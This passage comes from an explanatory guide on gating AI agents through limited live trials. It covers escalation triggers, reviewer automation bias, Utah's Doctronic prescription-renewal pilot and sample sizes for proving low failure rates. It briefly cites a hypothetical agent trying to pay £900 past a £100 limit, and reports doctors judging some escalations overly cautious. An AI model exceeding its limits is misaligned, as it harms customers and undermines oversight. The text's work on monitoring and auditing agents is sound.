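*Act or Escalate?* does something similar for escalation. A handover costs a person's labour, and a wrong action costs more. Suppose a handover costs the shop £4 in a clerk's time and an average mistake costs £80. If the agent has a probability *p* of being right, acting alone costs (1 − *p*) × £80 on average. Escalation is cheaper when that exceeds £4, which happens when *p* is below 95 percent.

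An agent that follows this rule will hand over many cases that it would have got right. Of 100 cases in which it is 94 percent sure, about 94 will not have needed a person, so a precision of 60 percent does not prove that the trigger is bad. At these prices, the shop's 400 unneeded escalations cost £1,600 and its 180 missed ones cost £14,400, so it should improve recall first. The calculation assumes that the agent's confidence is accurate, that the clerk is always right and that every mistake costs the same. The last assumption is the weakest, since some mistakes cost the shop £5 and others injure somebody.

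### What happened after the handover

A correct escalation can still go badly for the customer. The shop can measure the escalation path with a few records for each case:

- the time from the trigger to a person's first real reply, leaving out automatic messages
- whether the clerk asked for something that the customer had already told the agent
- whether the clerk solved the problem, and whether the customer came back about it
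- any harm, and how severe it was

The stage should measure waiting time for the slowest tenth of cases separately, because the average can look good even when some customers wait all day. Short waits during a small trial are also weak evidence that waits will be short at full rollout.

Repeated questions usually mean that the handover note was poor, but workers may ask few questions even after a poor note if they are putting in less effort. After emotional escalations at Alibaba, workers asked for less information, proposed fewer solutions and wrote fewer messages. Wang and colleagues think the workers saw little chance of rescuing these chats. The shop should therefore look at repeated questions together with the outcome of the chat.

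Alibaba's main outcome measure was whether the customer made contact again about the same problem within seven days. Compared with similar chats handled entirely by people, chats with emotional escalations had a repeat-contact rate 6 percentage points higher and took 41 percent longer. Chats with technical escalations took 19 percent longer, with no detectable change in repeat contacts. When supervisors stepped in on their own judgement, the repeat-contact rate was 3.2 points lower, although the evidence for that drop is weak.

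Ratings and repeat contacts can give different pictures of the agent's performance. Customers whose chats the agent finished alone gave ratings 0.86 points lower on the five-point scale, yet they were no more likely to get in touch again. Wang and colleagues suggest that these customers disliked how the agent communicated, not its solutions. Ratings alone would have understated how well the agent solved problems, and repeat contacts alone would have missed the customers' dissatisfaction. Customers also rated only 17 percent of the chats in the whole study, so ratings leave out most people.

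The shop needs to set a scale for harm in advance, for example from a small sum it can correct to an injury or a loss it can't reverse. *Proactive Service Agents* recommends recording near misses and successful reversals too. If the agent tries to pay £900 and the £100 limit blocks it, no customer loses anything, but the shop learns that the agent may try to exceed its limit. An article by lawyers on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, recommends that contracts for agent pilots separate errors that call for a fix and a retest from those that should pause or end the pilot.

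### Which figures to split

An overall average can also hide a fall in ratings among a small group of chats, as it did at Alibaba. The agent had no detectable effect on ratings across all chats, but ratings fell by 0.41 points among the standardised chats that it could take. They rose by 0.09 points among the other 94 percent, which people handled alone, apparently because workers had more attention to spare.

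Overall recall can also hide low recall for one kind of case. Suppose 30 of the shop's 780 cases that needed a person involved an injury, and the agent escalated only 12 of those. Recall for injuries is 40 percent, while overall recall is still 77 percent. The audit probably won't reveal this, because a random sample of 300 kept cases would most likely contain at most one of the 18 missed injuries. The shop should have clerks read every kept case that mentions a burn, a shock or a hospital, and rely on the random sample to find injuries that customers describe in other words.

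| Measure | Split by | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of escalations | Risk and case type | A few dangerous misses barely change the overall figure |
| Precision of escalations | Kind of escalation trigger | One poor trigger may cause most of the unneeded work |
| Missed starts | Case type | The filter may fail on one kind of request |
| Waiting time | Risk | A safety complaint should not wait as long as a late parcel |
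| Repeated questions | Kind of escalation trigger | The agent may explain a tool failure well and a dispute badly |
| Repeat contacts | Case type, and escalated or kept | Some problems bring customers back whoever handles them |

The total number of escalations is enough for planning how many clerks to employ. Each split of that total produces smaller groups with less certain figures, so it makes sense to choose the important splits before the stage starts.

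### Are reviewers a good enough standard?

All these error rates depend on people judging which cases needed a person. Automation bias, which can lead people to approve an agent's actions too readily, could also distort these judgements. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says the strength of this bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. A clerk who audits a tidy closed case may assume that the agent was right to keep it. The audit would then overlook some cases that the agent should have escalated, and recall would look too high.

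In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised experiment with 2,784 online workers. Each worker checked ten emissions figures that an AI had supposedly read from tables in company reports. The researchers had written the figures and planted errors in them. Workers caught 82 percent of garbled figures and about 77 percent of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31 percent of the errors that required them to understand the rules for what counted. A bonus for the most accurate workers made no clear difference. Every worker saw a suggestion, so the experiment can't show whether workers missed errors because they deferred to the AI or because the task was hard. Either could lead the shop's auditors to overlook missed escalations, since recognising many of them also depends on understanding a policy.

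Experts are also vulnerable to faulty AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's advice. Average scores were 84.9 percent with sound advice and 73.3 percent when three of the six pieces of advice contained deliberate errors. About 70 percent of the doctors consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician.

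Other studies found a smaller effect. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task. All four that found no bias involved experts on tasks that fitted their own work. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists showed clear automation bias in only about 7 percent of cases. They were more inclined to stick to their first assessment, even when the AI correctly contradicted it.

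The shop's clerks know their work, which should help, but reading 300 closed cases with no customer waiting is dull. The clerks may pay about as much attention as an online worker does, so it would be risky to assume that they catch everything.

One remedy is a blind second review. A clerk who did not handle the case reads the conversation up to the point of decision, without seeing what the agent did or why, and says whether a person should take over. Escalated and kept cases should be mixed together so that the clerk can't tell which are which. Two clerks can judge each case separately, but their agreement is good evidence only if neither has seen the agent's answer. Beck and colleagues note that reviewers who have all seen the same suggestion may agree because of it. They also found that workers flagged fewer errors when they had to supply the correct figure, so answering yes should take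 the clerk as much effort as answering no. Blind reviewers also make mistakes, and the pathologists' stubbornness suggests that they may defend them. The shop could show them the agent's reasons afterwards and record both their first and their revised answers.

Planted errors measure how much the reviewers miss. The shop could add 50 invented missed escalations to the audit pile, where they affect no customer. If clerks find 40, their catch rate is 80 percent. The 6 real missed escalations they found then suggest 7.5 in the sample, or 225 among all kept cases, and estimated recall drops from 77 to 73 percent. With the 31 percent catch rate from the hardest errors in Beck's experiment, recall would be about 51 percent. That is below the 61 to 90 percent range calculated earlier, which allows for an unlucky sample but not for errors the reviewers miss. The Mondaq article also notes that reviewers'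 catch rates may matter as much as the agent's error rate. The planted cases have to be as subtle as real ones, or the measured catch rate will be too high.

The stage should also measure later outcomes, which don't depend on a reviewer's opinion. A customer may return with the same problem, dispute the payment with her bank or report an injury that the agent overlooked. The shop needs a comparison group to interpret these signs, because 43 percent of chats in Alibaba's study led to another contact within a week, and people had handled most of them. If a customer doesn't return, that is only weak evidence that the problem was solved, since she may have given up. Some outcomes arrive late, so the shop should keep following these cases after its six-week stage ends.

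## What did Utah's prescription pilot show about when an AI hands a case to a doctor?

In the first five months of Utah's pilot, an AI that renews prescriptions passed 28 percent of requests to a doctor, and doctors judged about two-thirds of those handovers to be justified. They also wanted more information in 9 percent of the cases that the AI was ready to renew. The doctors worked for the company that makes the AI. They read every renewal before it went to a pharmacy, so the pilot has not yet shown what happens to patients when the AI acts alone.

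Doctronic, the company in the pilot, runs a health chatbot and sells video visits with doctors. Normally, only licensed professionals may prescribe in Utah, so Doctronic needed the state to waive some of its rules temporarily. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The parties signed it on 23 and 24 October 2025, despite the word "draft" in its title. It covered 12 months, and Doctronic could ask for one extension of up to 12 more.

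### How the AI handles a request

A patient proves her identity online and uploads a photo of her pill bottle or an old label. The AI reads the drug and dose and checks them against Surescripts, a national database of prescriptions. It then asks whether the drug still works and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and laboratory tests. If the answers fit its clinical guidelines, it recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. It is not allowed to start a new drug or change a treatment plan.

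The agreement lists 192 drugs, including blood pressure tablets, antidepressants and contraceptives. The list excludes controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, according to a memo of 6 May by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026). The monitoring exclusion is not strict, because the list includes the diabetes drug metformin, for which, according to the same memo, kidney tests matter.

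The AI must hand a case to a doctor if the case falls outside its guidelines, contains conflicting information or suggests a complication from the drug. For example, it must do so if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can also refer it to a Doctronic doctor. The agreement mentions "predetermined safety thresholds" for complex cases but gives no values, so an outsider can't check whether the AI applied them correctly.

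When the AI escalates a case to a doctor, the patient gets a telehealth appointment, according to Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026), a blog post on the pilot's first results. If the AI can't identify the patient or read the label, it instead tells her that it can't help and gives her an email address for technical support. She may be about to run out of blood pressure tablets, but an escalation rate that counts only handovers to doctors would not include her.

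The AI can also miss a reason to escalate because it lacks the relevant information. Surescripts shows which drugs pharmacies dispensed, but not test results, blood pressure readings or hospital notes. If a patient forgets to mention a new diagnosis of kidney disease, nothing conflicts with her answers, so no escalation trigger fires. A reviewing doctor who relies on what the AI gathered may miss it too. The memo recommends that Doctronic encourage patients to share their full health record or have a free appointment, and record the reason if they decline. The office decided against making this compulsory, partly because many people have no regular doctor, including about 22 percent of adults in Utah by one estimate.

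The memo also proposes replacing some of the AI's judgement with fixed rules. Before renewing any of three drugs that prevent blood clots, the AI would have to ask about unusual bleeding, signs of bleeding in the brain, new painkillers and planned procedures. Any "yes" would send the case to a doctor. Flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, would come off the list.

These proposals came after members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards publicly criticized the drug list. Reading the list was enough to find these problems, without a live stage. Clinical experts had reviewed the list before launch and had several drugs removed, but flecainide stayed on it.

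### 250 patients, or 250 per drug class?

The agreement sets the limit for doctors' review at 250 patients in total. Fortune (2026) incorrectly reported that doctors would review the first 250 renewals "per medication category", and Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* gave a similar account.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
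| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, after the prescription has gone out |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month, and escalated cases each quarter |

The agreement's drug list has nine classes, so 250 renewals in each would have required 2,250 reviews, including 250 for drugs that prevent blood clots. With only 250 patients in total, phase one might include just a few who take such a drug. The next section works out how that affects what 250 cases can prove.

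Some accounts also leave out the full review in phase two. The agreement requires doctors to read every decision for another 1,000 patients before sampling begins. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fortune that the company would sample 10 percent of interactions after the first 250. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a 10 percent sample.

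Even after it reaches 250 patients, Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" before phase one can end, the state wrote in April. The agreement lists what Doctronic should measure, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark. Nobody decided in advance how much disagreement would be too much, so the agreement falls short of a proper gate.

### The first five months, per 100 requests

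The state published a data sheet in May 2026. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, Fierce Healthcare and Marginal Revolution report its percentages, but none gives the number of cases. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. The pilot was still in phase one in August, but it may have had 250 or more patients by then, since the state could extend that phase.

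The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91 percent of these recommendations. It escalated the other 28 percent. Doctors judged 69 percent of the escalations appropriate and 31 percent overly cautious. For every 100 requests, that means roughly:

| | Doctor thought the case needed more than the AI's check | Doctor thought the AI could renew | Total |
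|---|---|---|---|
| AI escalated | 19 | 9 | 28 |
| AI recommended renewal | 6 | 66 | 72 |

The AI's escalations had a precision of 69 percent. Recall was about three-quarters, because the AI escalated 19 of the 25 cases that the doctors thought needed something further. This counts the 6 disputed renewals as missed escalations, because the doctor wanted something more, such as a laboratory result, and the AI escalates other cases for that reason. Some of the 6 may have needed only another question from the AI, in which case recall was higher.

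Doctors thought that the AI could have renewed about 75 of the 100 prescriptions, so a system that always recommended renewal would have agreed with them about 75 percent of the time. Doctronic's AI did clearly better, at 91 percent, but a high agreement rate is easier to reach than it looks because doctors approve most renewals.

Before the launch, Doctronic cited a much higher figure from its own study of 500 urgent-care visits, in which the AI's treatment plans matched clinicians' 99.2 percent of the time. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81 percent of those visits. The pilot's lower figure does not show a decline, because deciding whether a renewal needs a doctor is a different task.

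*Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's page on the pilot, gives some early safety information. After about three months, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the office. Doctronic had analysed the cases in which its AI and the doctors disagreed, and rated none above "minor-to-moderate" risk. That is reassuring about the disputed cases, but the absence of reported incidents is weaker evidence because a doctor could stop any bad renewal before the patient received the drug.

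### How 91 percent became 97

When the first doctor asked for more information about a recommended renewal, a second doctor read the case. According to the data sheet, agreement rises to 97 percent if a renewal is counted as appropriate when either doctor approved it.

Out of 100 recommended renewals, the first doctor approved 91 and questioned 9. The second doctor approved about 6 of those 9. The second doctor did not review the 91 approved renewals, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it, however good or bad the AI was. If both doctors decided by tossing a coin, the first would approve about 50 of 100 renewals and the second would approve about 25 of the other 50, for a reported agreement of about 75 percent.

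The second doctor approved 6 renewals that the first had not. If the two doctors are equally strict and judge independently of each other's verdicts, the first should have approved about as many that the second would not. A second reading of all 100 should therefore have produced about 6 new objections among the 91 approved renewals.

| Of 100 recommended renewals | Second doctor approves | Second doctor questions |
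|---|---|---|
| First doctor approves | 85 (estimate) | 6 (estimate) |
| First doctor questions | 6 | 3 |

On this estimate, both doctors would approve 85 percent of the recommendations, a single doctor would approve 91 percent, and at least one of two would approve 97 percent. The assumption may not hold, because a doctor who knows that a colleague has questioned a case may read it more suspiciously, or may want to clear it.

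The second reading is still useful because doctors differ, and one doctor's wish for another test doesn't prove that the AI was wrong. The second doctors approved 6 of the 9 disputed renewals, fewer than the 8 expected at the usual approval rate of 91 percent, so they were not simply approving every case. The 3 that neither doctor approved are the most likely to be real errors.

Recall depends heavily on which renewals count as missed escalations. If only the renewals that both doctors questioned count, there were about 2 missed escalations per 100 requests instead of 6, and recall rises from three-quarters to about 90 percent.

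Utah officials claimed in *Healthcare AI*, their slides for the medical licensing board, that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. The estimate above supports this, since it implies that two doctors would agree on 88 percent of the recommendations. The slides give no figure, though, and measuring agreement between doctors properly would require a second doctor to review renewals that the first had approved. The state could have a second doctor review a random share of all cases without knowing the first doctor's verdict, and ask a third to settle disagreements.

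### What a 10 percent sample would miss

In phase one, a doctor reads every case that the AI would have kept. This lets the state count the missed escalations that doctors notice, whereas the refund shop had to estimate its own from an audit sample. The doctor can also correct errors before they affect the patient.

Phase three would change both of these things. Suppose the AI renews 1,000 prescriptions in a month and doctors would question 9 percent of them. Doctors who reviewed every renewal would find all 90, but if they reviewed a 10 percent sample they would find about 9, and the other 81 or so patients would receive their drugs without a doctor checking the renewal. The sample would still give a fair estimate of the overall rate, and the quarterly analysis could still pick up unneeded escalations.

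Rare errors are a bigger problem. If 2 of the 1,000 renewals are dangerous, a 10 percent sample has only a 19 percent chance of including at least one. A 5 percent sample, which the agreement also allows, has a 10 percent chance. If 20 of the renewals are for blood thinners, the 10 percent sample will contain about 2 of them, far too few to show whether the AI handles these drugs safely.

The review would also come later. When doctors check once a month, a patient with a 30-day supply may have taken most of it before anyone notices a mistake. Patients and pharmacists can still ask for a doctor, and from phase two Doctronic has to report how often they do. But a patient on a diuretic may not know to ask, because she may not notice a change in her blood salts that a laboratory test would show.

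### What would justify approving more?

Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that, after the results on overcaution, the company can "tune the system" to approve more medications. That could reduce unnecessary referrals, which affected about 9 in every 100 patients and may have left some without their medicine while they waited. But an AI that escalates less readily will probably also fail to send doctors some of the 19 cases they wanted to see.

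Suppose a tuned version renews prescriptions in 7 of the 9 unneeded escalations and 3 of the 19 justified ones. It then escalates 18 cases, of which 16 are justified. The share of overly cautious escalations improves from 31 to 11 percent, but missed escalations rise from 6 to 9 and recall drops to 64 percent.

The label "overly cautious" may also reflect hindsight if a doctor applied it after talking to the patient, because she then had information the AI lacked. For example, the AI might have escalated because a blood test was missing, and the doctor might then have learned that the result was normal. Escalating would still have been right given the information the AI had.

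Doctronic has to log every decision, so it could run past requests through a tuned version of the AI and count how many justified escalations would disappear. Doctors from outside the company should judge those cases without seeing what either version decided. Doctronic should then split the results by drug and by reason for escalation. If most of the unnecessary escalations came from harmless mismatches in the pharmacy record, for instance, it could relax that trigger and leave the others unchanged.

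The tuned version should then go back through full review before prescriptions are sent, because the 91 percent figure was measured on the old version. Knowing how patients fared in the following months would also help, since two doctors can agree on a renewal that later causes harm.

The state's AI office has not pushed for more approvals. It wrote in the data sheet that overcaution was "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and that the office was in no rush to reduce it. More generally, Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, is concerned that companies may alter a tool significantly after its adoption without the scrutiny it got at the start, TechTarget reported.

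### The call for suspension

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately, pending further discussion. They had learned of it only after it went live. They argued that every renewal is a clinical decision because a doctor may need to adjust the dose, look for side effects and interactions, and check that the drug still works. Without that review, a patient may stay on the wrong treatment for months or years.

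The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials said that a doctor was reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. They added that medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it did not meet safety benchmarks. They invited the board to review the agreement and escalation rates as data came in.

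This is a good answer for phase one, but it doesn't address the later phases, in which most renewals would reach the patient before a doctor had read them, and eventually without a doctor reading them at all. AP's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that by July the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. It also reported that none of the five AI specialists overseeing the programme was a doctor.

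The state medical board's complaint about the process is harder to dismiss, because Doctronic's proposal, which is part of the agreement, described the pilot as a chance for the board to learn and promised to share results with it. The state has since set up a joint working group with the board.

The board also had reason to want better data. The published figures come from reviews by Doctronic's own doctors, whose employer benefits if the pilot advances. This doesn't show that the doctors were lenient, and they questioned 9 percent of the AI's recommendations. But doctors who see a recommendation before forming their own judgment may be inclined to agree with it, and nobody has published a comparison with outside reviewers.

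The patients chose to use the service, so they may differ from people who get renewals elsewhere. Most were also presumably honest about their health. An outside team that tried to defeat the system found potential weaknesses, although the state concluded that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. After three months, the state had no robust evidence about benefits because it had left most of those measurements for later phases.

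The state has started an independent review to check the reported data. The agreement's first 12 months ended in October. In November, HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reported that Utah had kept the Doctronic programme and dropped two drugs from its list, but did not mention any results from the review or an extension of the agreement.

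Utah has set stricter terms for some of its newer pilots. In one, an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne creams and gels, and a doctor chosen by the licensing board oversees the reviews. In another, the company August AI will renew prescriptions for about 148 drugs, starting with lower-risk ones. FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that outside evaluators will assess that pilot. According to HealthDay, August AI also needs written approval from regulators before it reduces human oversight.

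## How many cases does the stage need?

If an agent handles 250 cases without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.2 percent. Lowering that upper limit to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 cases without a failure. The number of cases a limited live stage needs therefore depends on the failure rate the organisation can accept. It can accept a higher rate if it limits the damage each failure can do.

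### What a clean record proves

Suppose the refund agent fails in a share *p* of its cases, and each case is independent of the others. The chance that it gets *n* cases right in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An agent that fails 10 percent of the time has a 12 percent chance of getting through 20 cases without a failure, so a clean record of 20 is weak evidence against a failure rate of 10 percent.

By the usual convention, the shop can rule out a failure rate if an agent with that rate would handle all *n* cases without a failure less than 5 percent of the time. The upper limit is the rate *p* at which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, or *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). This is close to 3/*n* unless *n* is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

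| Cases without a failure | 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate | Shortcut, 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Utah's pilot could not rule out a 1 percent rate of dangerous renewals, even with none among its first 250 patients. If five of those patients took a blood thinner, the upper limit on the rate for that group would be 45 percent.

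GitLab, which sells software-development tools that include AI agents, gives similar figures in *意思決定に耐えるエージェント型AIパイロットの設計法*, the Japanese edition of its *How to design a decision-grade pilot for agentic AI*. It warns that 20 successes in 20 runs do not demonstrate 99 percent reliability, because the true failure rate could be close to 14 percent. With 18 successes in 20, the true success rate could be from about 70 to 97 percent. GitLab recommends reporting counts and uncertainty along with percentages. Readers can check this arithmetic themselves, which is useful because GitLab, as a vendor, has an interest in how buyers run pilots.

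A gate can account for this uncertainty by allowing an inconclusive result as well as a pass or a fail. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing agents that may behave differently on each run, calculates a confidence interval for the success rate. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the required rate and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the result is inconclusive. If the shop requires a success rate of 90 percent and uses a 95 percent interval, 18 out of 20 is inconclusive, and so is 20 out of 20. Even with no failures, the agent would need at least 35 cases to pass. If the result is inconclusive, the shop can collect more cases or keep the agent's authority as it is, but it cannot count the result as a pass.

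### When the agent makes some mistakes

When an agent fails in some cases, as most do, the number of cases the stage needs depends mostly on the gap between the agent's true failure rate and the highest rate the organisation will accept.

Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, worked out how large this effect is. In the systems they studied, one AI model writes an answer and a second model scores it. If the score is too low, the first model tries again. An answer that scores high enough within a set number of attempts goes out without human review, and any other case goes to a person. The required score and the maximum number of attempts form an escalation trigger. Before deployment, experts check a set of answers that passed, and the method approves a trigger only if the evidence is strong enough that its error rate is below a set limit. If it can't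 approve any trigger, every case goes to a person.

In one simulation, Cho and Sun set the limit at 10 percent errors and aimed to automate 90 percent of tasks. To reach that goal at least nine times in ten, the method needed 600 expert checks when the system's error rate was 5 percent and 16,300 when it was 9 percent. The number of checks grew 27-fold as the gap between the error rate and the limit shrank from 5 points to 1, close to the 25-fold increase their theory predicts. In that theory, the number of checks grows with the inverse square of the gap, so a slightly better agent can need far fewer checks.

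Cho and Sun also prove that no method can avoid this growth. Right and wrong answers can look the same in the logs, so the shop can't make up for a lack of clerks by running the system more often without expert checks.

Their more demanding test on real material used questions about companies' financial reports, with an error limit of 5 percent. It compared 30 triggers, each combining one of three required scores with a limit of one to ten attempts. With 1,000 checks, the method approved a trigger in only 3 of 30 repetitions. With 5,000 checks, it chose the same trigger in 29 of 30. That trigger let the AI answer 25 percent of the questions, with an error rate of 1.2 percent. On a harder subset, 800 checks were never enough to approve a trigger, although one had an error rate of only about 1.5 percent.

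Proving that an error rate of 1.5 percent is below 5 percent is harder than it seems. With 30 triggers to compare, a bad one is more likely to look good by luck, so the method requires stronger evidence for each. Most of the checks were also of answers that had passed under a looser required score, and these provided no evidence about the strictest trigger.

A shop that settles on one threshold in advance needs far fewer checks. Clerks could check 208 randomly chosen cases that the agent kept, and pass the agent if they find at most 5 errors. An agent with a 5 percent error rate would pass less than 5 percent of the time, while one with a 1.5 percent error rate would pass about 90 percent of the time. So it makes sense to compare many thresholds on past cases and take only the best one into the live stage.

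### Rare cases may never appear

Suppose that one case in 1,000 needs an urgent handover, such as a message from a customer who is still using a kettle that gave her a shock. The chance that 250 cases include at least one of these is 1 − 0.999²⁵⁰, or about 22 percent. Nearly four in five stages of that size would therefore give no evidence of how the agent handles the situation that worries the shop most.

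A longer stage with a partial audit doesn't solve this. If the agent handles 5,000 cases and clerks read a random 10 percent, they read 500 and have about a 39 percent chance of seeing an urgent case. They would have to read about 3,000 to raise that chance to 95 percent.

One urgent case shows very little about how the agent handles urgent cases. To show that it misses fewer than 5 percent of them, the shop would need 59 urgent cases without a miss. If one case in 1,000 is urgent, that takes about 59,000 cases. The shop's agent receives 10,000 cases in six weeks, so this would take about eight months.

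### What makes the real uncertainty larger

All these calculations treat each case as separate evidence, but real cases often resemble each other. Suppose the shop's 250 cases come from 25 faulty deliveries, with ten customers complaining about each one in much the same words. If the agent always treats the ten alike, the shop has only 25 independent cases, and the upper limit after a clean record rises from 1.2 to 11 percent. In practice the cases would differ somewhat, so the limit would be between these figures.

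Repeated runs of a written test case cause a similar problem. Twenty runs of one invented complaint show how consistently the agent handles that complaint, but not how it would handle 20 different customers. Likewise, a conversation should count as one case even if the agent makes 12 decisions in it. Cho and Sun's guarantee allows attempts within a task to depend on each other but requires the tasks to be independent.

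Some situations won't occur during the stage. A stage in February and March contains no Christmas returns, no summer heatwave that breaks fridges and perhaps no product recall. Taking twice as many cases from the same weeks would lower the calculated limit, but the shop would still learn nothing about December.

The agent may also change partway through. If the shop switches to a new model after 150 clean cases and then sees another 100, only the last 100 count towards the upper limit for the version it plans to roll out, which is 3 percent. The shop could save small changes for the end of the stage, but it shouldn't delay fixing a dangerous fault to avoid restarting the count.

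### Stopping as soon as the figures look good

A team that watches its results every day will be tempted to end the stage on a good day, which makes it easier for a bad agent to pass. Suppose the shop requires 59 cases in a row without a failure, which would normally rule out a failure rate of 5 percent. Suppose also that after each failure, the team makes a fix that has no real effect and restarts the count. An agent that fails in 5 percent of cases has about a 5 percent chance of passing on the first attempt. But if the team keeps going, the agent will eventually pass, on average after about 390 cases.

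Sequential testing lets a team check the results as often as it likes without raising the risk of a wrong pass, because the stopping rule accounts for repeated checks from the start.

The shop could do this with a running score that starts at 1. The shop wants to rule out a failure rate of 5 percent or more, and it hopes the true rate is about 1 percent. It multiplies the score by 0.99/0.95 after each correct case, which raises it by about 4 percent, and divides the score by 5 after each failure. The agent passes if the score ever reaches 20.

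For an agent that fails exactly 5 percent of the time, the gains and losses cancel out, so the average score stays at 1. The chance that the score ever reaches 20 is therefore at most 1 in 20, because a higher chance would push the average above 1. For a worse agent, the chance is even smaller. The 1 in 20 limit holds whether the team checks the score once a month or after every case.

An agent with no failures passes after 73 cases, only 14 more than it would need in a test with a fixed number of cases and no early looks. With one failure it needs 113 cases in total, and with two it needs 153. An agent with a true failure rate of 1 percent would pass after about 120 cases on average. The shop must choose the multipliers and the passing score before it sees any results, and reset the score to 1 if it changes the agent in a way that could affect the agent's decisions. It can still halt the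 stage at any time because of harm to customers, since stopping a bad agent early can't cause a wrong pass.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) applies the same idea to kinds of failure that nobody has seen yet. An older method, the Good-Turing estimate, uses the number of kinds seen exactly once to estimate the chance that the next case brings a new kind. If 250 checked cases contain eight kinds of failure, five of which occurred only once, that chance is about 5 in 250, or 2 percent. The paper gives an upper limit on this estimate that stays valid however often the results are checked, whereas the usual limit is valid only at a sample size chosen in advance. In a test on records of AI agents at work, the paper's limit was also tighter, and it held at every point up to 3,000 observations about 97 percent of the time. A language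 model identified the failures in those records, so the count would omit any kind it couldn't recognise.

### Getting more from the same amount of checking

The shop can learn more from its clerks' time by auditing a larger share of high-risk cases, which is called stratified auditing. Suppose 300 of the 9,000 cases the agent kept mention an injury, a threat of legal action or something else that makes a mistake serious. The clerks read all 300 and a random 300 of the other 8,700.

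| Group of kept cases | Cases | Cases read | Missed escalations found | Estimated total in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 300 | 300 | 35 | 35 |
| Other | 8,700 | 300 | 5 | 145 |

When the shop weights these results, each ordinary case that the clerks read counts as 29 cases, and each high-risk case counts as one. This gives an estimate of 35 + 5 × 29, or 180, missed escalations. Without weights, the shop would take the rate among the cases read, 40 in 600, apply it to all its cases, and wrongly conclude that the agent missed about 600. The estimate for ordinary cases is rough because it rests on five missed escalations, but the shop doesn't have to estimate the number for cases that could hurt someone, because the clerks read all of them.

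For events that almost never occur, the shop can plant cases. Its staff could pose as customers and send 60 different messages about electric shocks, burns and smoke, spread across the six weeks. If the agent hands over all 60, the upper limit on its miss rate for messages of this kind is about 5 percent. The shop can use real traffic to measure how often such messages arrive. If they make up one in 1,000 cases, the agent would miss an urgent handover in at most about one case in 20,000. Showing this with ordinary traffic alone would take about 60,000 cases without a miss.

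The saving is large, but it depends on how realistic the planted messages are. Staff tend to write clearly and mention the danger early, whereas a real customer may mention it only after three paragraphs about a late delivery. The shop could base its planted messages on old complaints and have someone outside the project write some of them. It must also exclude planted messages when estimating how common urgent cases are.

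Planting cases is less useful for testing seasonal changes, because the mix and volume of cases in a busy December are hard to imitate. Ideally the stage should cover a full business cycle, which for a shop means a year. A shorter stage can include at least one month-end and one sale, and replay last December's cases, with the agent's limits kept in place until it has worked through a real Christmas.

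The last remedy is to claim only what was tested in the stage. For example, a team could report that one named version missed no urgent handovers in 3,000 fully checked cases of damaged goods, worth up to £100 each, between February and April. "The agent is 99.9 percent reliable" would be too broad. When a pilot is too small for the threshold that matters, GitLab recommends planning enough runs or admitting that the evidence doesn't support the claim.

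### Do these numbers make pilots endless?

A manager could reasonably object that no pilot would finish under these rules. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases without a failure, and one in a million takes 3 million. Companies don't normally check 3,000 of a new clerk's decisions before letting her pay refunds. While the pilot runs, customers wait longer than they need to, and clerks spend their days reading closed cases.

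GitLab warns that a pilot without an agreed next decision drifts into an open-ended experiment. A shop that has decided what it will do after a pass, a fail or an inconclusive result can stop when it gets one of them. The comparison with the clerk is fair up to a point, but a new clerk usually starts with a low payment limit and a supervisor nearby. An agent that misreads the returns policy also gets every affected case wrong until somebody notices, not just one clerk's share.

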